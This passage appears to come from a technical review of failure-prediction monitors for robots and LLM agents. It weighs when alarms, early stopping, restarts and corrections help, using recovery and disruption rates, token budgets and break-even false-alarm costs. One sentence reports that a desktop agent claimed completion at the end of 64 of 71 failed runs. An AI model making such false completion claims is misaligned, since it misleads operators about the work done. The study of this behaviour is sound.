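2. Restore each saved state, apply a chosen response and let the robot continue. Do this 4 times with small random disturbances, and 16 times where the result is close to the limit.
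3. Make a cautious estimate of the chance of success from each state. The last state at which it is at least 50% is the last recoverable point.

Whether an accurate alarm improves the outcome depends on the response to it. For one controller, only 14 of 66 failed runs had any state from which simply continuing would succeed at least half the time. The number rose to 33 with a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, sometimes lowers and releases the object, and then backs away. Allowing either response raised it to 34. For a deliberately weakened version of the controller, 51 of 87 failed runs were recoverable by continuing, but only 41 were with the same script.

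When the response was to continue, every real monitor gave its alarm after the last recoverable point in more than half of the failures that could be compared. Alarms at random times were also too late in about 73% of recoverable failures, because the last recoverable point tends to come early. For example, if it is at step 60 of a 220-step run, 160 of the 220 possible alarm times (73%) are too late. A monitor that is late 73% of the time is therefore no better or worse at timing than chance. On the controller with 66 failures, the activation probe's timing was within the range expected from random alarms.

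The researchers also calculated how many false alarms an operator can afford if every alarm stops the robot and resets it for a new attempt:

break-even false-alarm rate = (failures per success × average saving per failure) / cost of one false alarm

The unit of loss was one reset, and a typical successful run counted as 0.1. The same controller had 0.159 failures per success. A monitor based on how long the arm had been nearly still caught 88% of the failures, but at step 133 on average, so it saved only 0.079 units per failure. Each false alarm added about 1.24 units of loss, because it wasted a good run and required another. The break-even false-alarm rate was therefore 0.159 × 0.079 / 1.24, or 1.0%, while the monitor's actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that stopped every failure at the first step would break even at only about 3%.

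These results assume that resets are expensive. When the researchers valued a successful run at half the cost of a reset, the monitor still lost money, but less of it. Where 34% of runs failed, the activation probe lowered costs in some tests. Across all comparisons, 61 of the 75 verdicts based on the usual measures of detection and timing favoured the real monitors, but none of the 15 based on cost compared with never intervening did.

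### How accurate early stopping has to be

Stopping a coding run without restarting it frees tokens for other tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs to find when this helps an operator with a fixed token budget. Their baseline policy already favoured tasks with a high chance of success per token. They added artificial monitors with chosen within-task AUROCs that could each stop a run after five turns.

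| Runs and token budget | Within-task AUROC at which stopping began to help |
|---|---|
| Laguna-XS.2, 10 million tokens | about 0.84 |
| Laguna-XS.2, 5 million tokens | about 0.93 |
| SWE-rebench, 2 to 10 million tokens | none, even with a perfect monitor |
| SWE-rebench, 25 million tokens | a perfect monitor helped |

Real early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. With one added, the baseline policy solved an average of 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks out of 250, a difference that could be due to chance. When the artificial monitors made most of their mistakes on hard tasks, the requirement for Laguna-XS.2 rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. The requirement is probably this high because the baseline already avoids unpromising tasks, which leaves fewer failures for a monitor to stop. An operator who has to attempt every task might benefit from a weaker monitor, so 0.84 is not a general standard.

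Srinivasan and colleagues used a similar replay to test restarts. They used a trained predictor to select which runs to abandon at 20,000 tokens, and each replacement had to finish within the original budget. With a budget of 75,000 tokens, restarts guided by the predictor solved up to 1.98 percentage points more tasks than random restarts at the same rate. Nearly all of that gain came from restarting less often on easy tasks, and at most 0.24 points came from picking out the worse attempts at a task.

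Letting every run continue without restarts solved more tasks with fewer tokens than 216 of the 224 restart policies tested, and tied with seven of the others. In one setting, 28.7% of attempts succeeded when runs were left uninterrupted, compared with 20.7% when the predictor triggered restarts. A replacement run has less budget and must explore the code again, so a predictor that beats random restarts does not show that restarting is worthwhile.

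### Corrections that disrupt a run

Replays cannot show how an agent reacts to being corrected. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with live agents. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.94, measured on a pooled set of only 21 held-out tasks. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, these corrections lowered the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38%. Another model, GLM-4.7, lost between 0 and 4 percentage points. Most of the damage came from corrections in the first two steps, when the agent was often already on the right track. A third model, Qwen-3-8B, succeeded 57% of the time without corrections, 51% with the monitor's corrections, and 49% with corrections made equally often but at random moments, so most of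 the harm came from interrupting the agent at all.

The researchers measure the overall effect with two rates. The recovery rate is the share of failed tasks that succeed with the intervention, and the disruption rate is the share of successful tasks that fail with it:

change in success = failure rate × recovery rate − success rate × disruption rate

The intervention helps if the agent's failure rate exceeds disruption / (disruption + recovery), where recovery is the share of failing runs that it turns into successes and disruption is the share of successful runs that it turns into failures. In a pilot on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household, the recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate was 56%, which puts the threshold at 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the predicted effect was a gain. On the full set of 202 tasks, adding warnings raised the success rate from 5.8%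 to 8.6%.

Such a pilot needs few runs, but its estimates are rough. At that failure rate, even three passes over 50 tasks leave only about 16 successful runs for estimating disruption. Both rates include chance changes, because some outcomes change when a run is repeated, even without an intervention. The difference between recoveries and disruptions is still correct on average.

Better prediction would have helped only a little. Correcting only the runs that were going to fail would have gained 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have gained 7 to 11 points.

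### Where acting on alarms has helped

Wang and colleagues report the clearest gain for coding agents. After an alarm, their method restarts the agent with a clean conversation, and the agent can inspect, apply or ignore the edits from the abandoned run. They compared this with an ordinary restart on 100 tasks, each run five times, using the same alarms. The counts below are calculated from their percentages for Qwen3.6-27B, with a 25% limit on false alarms.

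| Response to 194 alarms in 500 runs | Rescued, of 114 failing runs | Lost, of 80 successful runs | Success rate | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 66.6% | 0% |
| Ordinary restart | 23 | 22 | 66.8% | 18% |
| Restart with earlier edits | 33 | 7 | 71.8% | 44% |

Most of the advantage came from undoing the harm of false alarms. An ordinary restart lost 22 good runs, and offering the old edits reduced that to 7. Replacement attempts also got a fresh budget, unlike those in Srinivasan and colleagues' replay, so the two results do not conflict. Because this method used 44% more tokens, an operator should also compare it with other ways of using the same number of tokens, such as more attempts at each task.

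The same monitor can save compute if the operator stops flagged runs. With a 5% limit on false alarms, this saved 14.6% to 20.4% of the tokens across four models. It also lost about 5% of the successes, so the saving per solved task was roughly 10% to 16%.

Savings were larger for small models on short tasks. *Doomed from the Start* tested activation probes on models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in a crafting game and a simulated online shop with at most 20 rounds. With thresholds set to keep 90% of the successful runs, stopping flagged runs saved between 25% and 60% of the tokens. At a 95% target, the best savings in the two environments were 45% and 41.5%. *Doomed from the Start* did not restart the stopped runs, so the models also solved fewer tasks. If a probe mainly detects hard tasks, an operator might save even more by not starting those tasks.

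Another approach is to train the monitor to predict whether a response will help. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) restored ALFWorld runs to the same point to compare continuing, quitting and handing over to an expert. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. A threshold on failure risk cannot separate these two groups, however well calibrated the risk estimate is.

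They then trained a controller on the results of the different actions and tested it on 300 new tasks, where it could call GPT-5.4 to take over from a weaker agent. It succeeded on 45% of tasks and handed over 35%, while a controller based on failure risk succeeded on 37% and handed over 48%. The advantage was small on two sets of reasoning questions, and the training required an environment that could be restored exactly. Kumar and colleagues also use their CURA monitor to decide when a desktop agent needs help. This matters because the agent claimed to have finished at the end of 64 of its 71 failed runs.

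### Testing the alarm together with the response

Even operators who cannot restore earlier states can measure how much the response helps. They can leave a random subset of flagged runs alone, as described earlier for estimating precision, and compare the outcomes with those of flagged runs that received the response. Randomizing only after an alarm requires fewer runs than randomizing every run, because the response changes nothing in runs without an alarm.

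In Wang and colleagues' results, restarting with earlier edits raised success by 5.2 percentage points over all runs and by 13.4 points among flagged runs, from 80 of 194 to 106 of 194. Detecting the overall difference with 80% probability would take about 1,230 runs in each group, or 2,460 in total. Detecting the difference among flagged runs would take about 215 flagged runs in each group, or 430 in total, which the monitor would produce in about 1,100 runs. Both estimates assume independent runs, so repeated attempts at the same tasks would require more.
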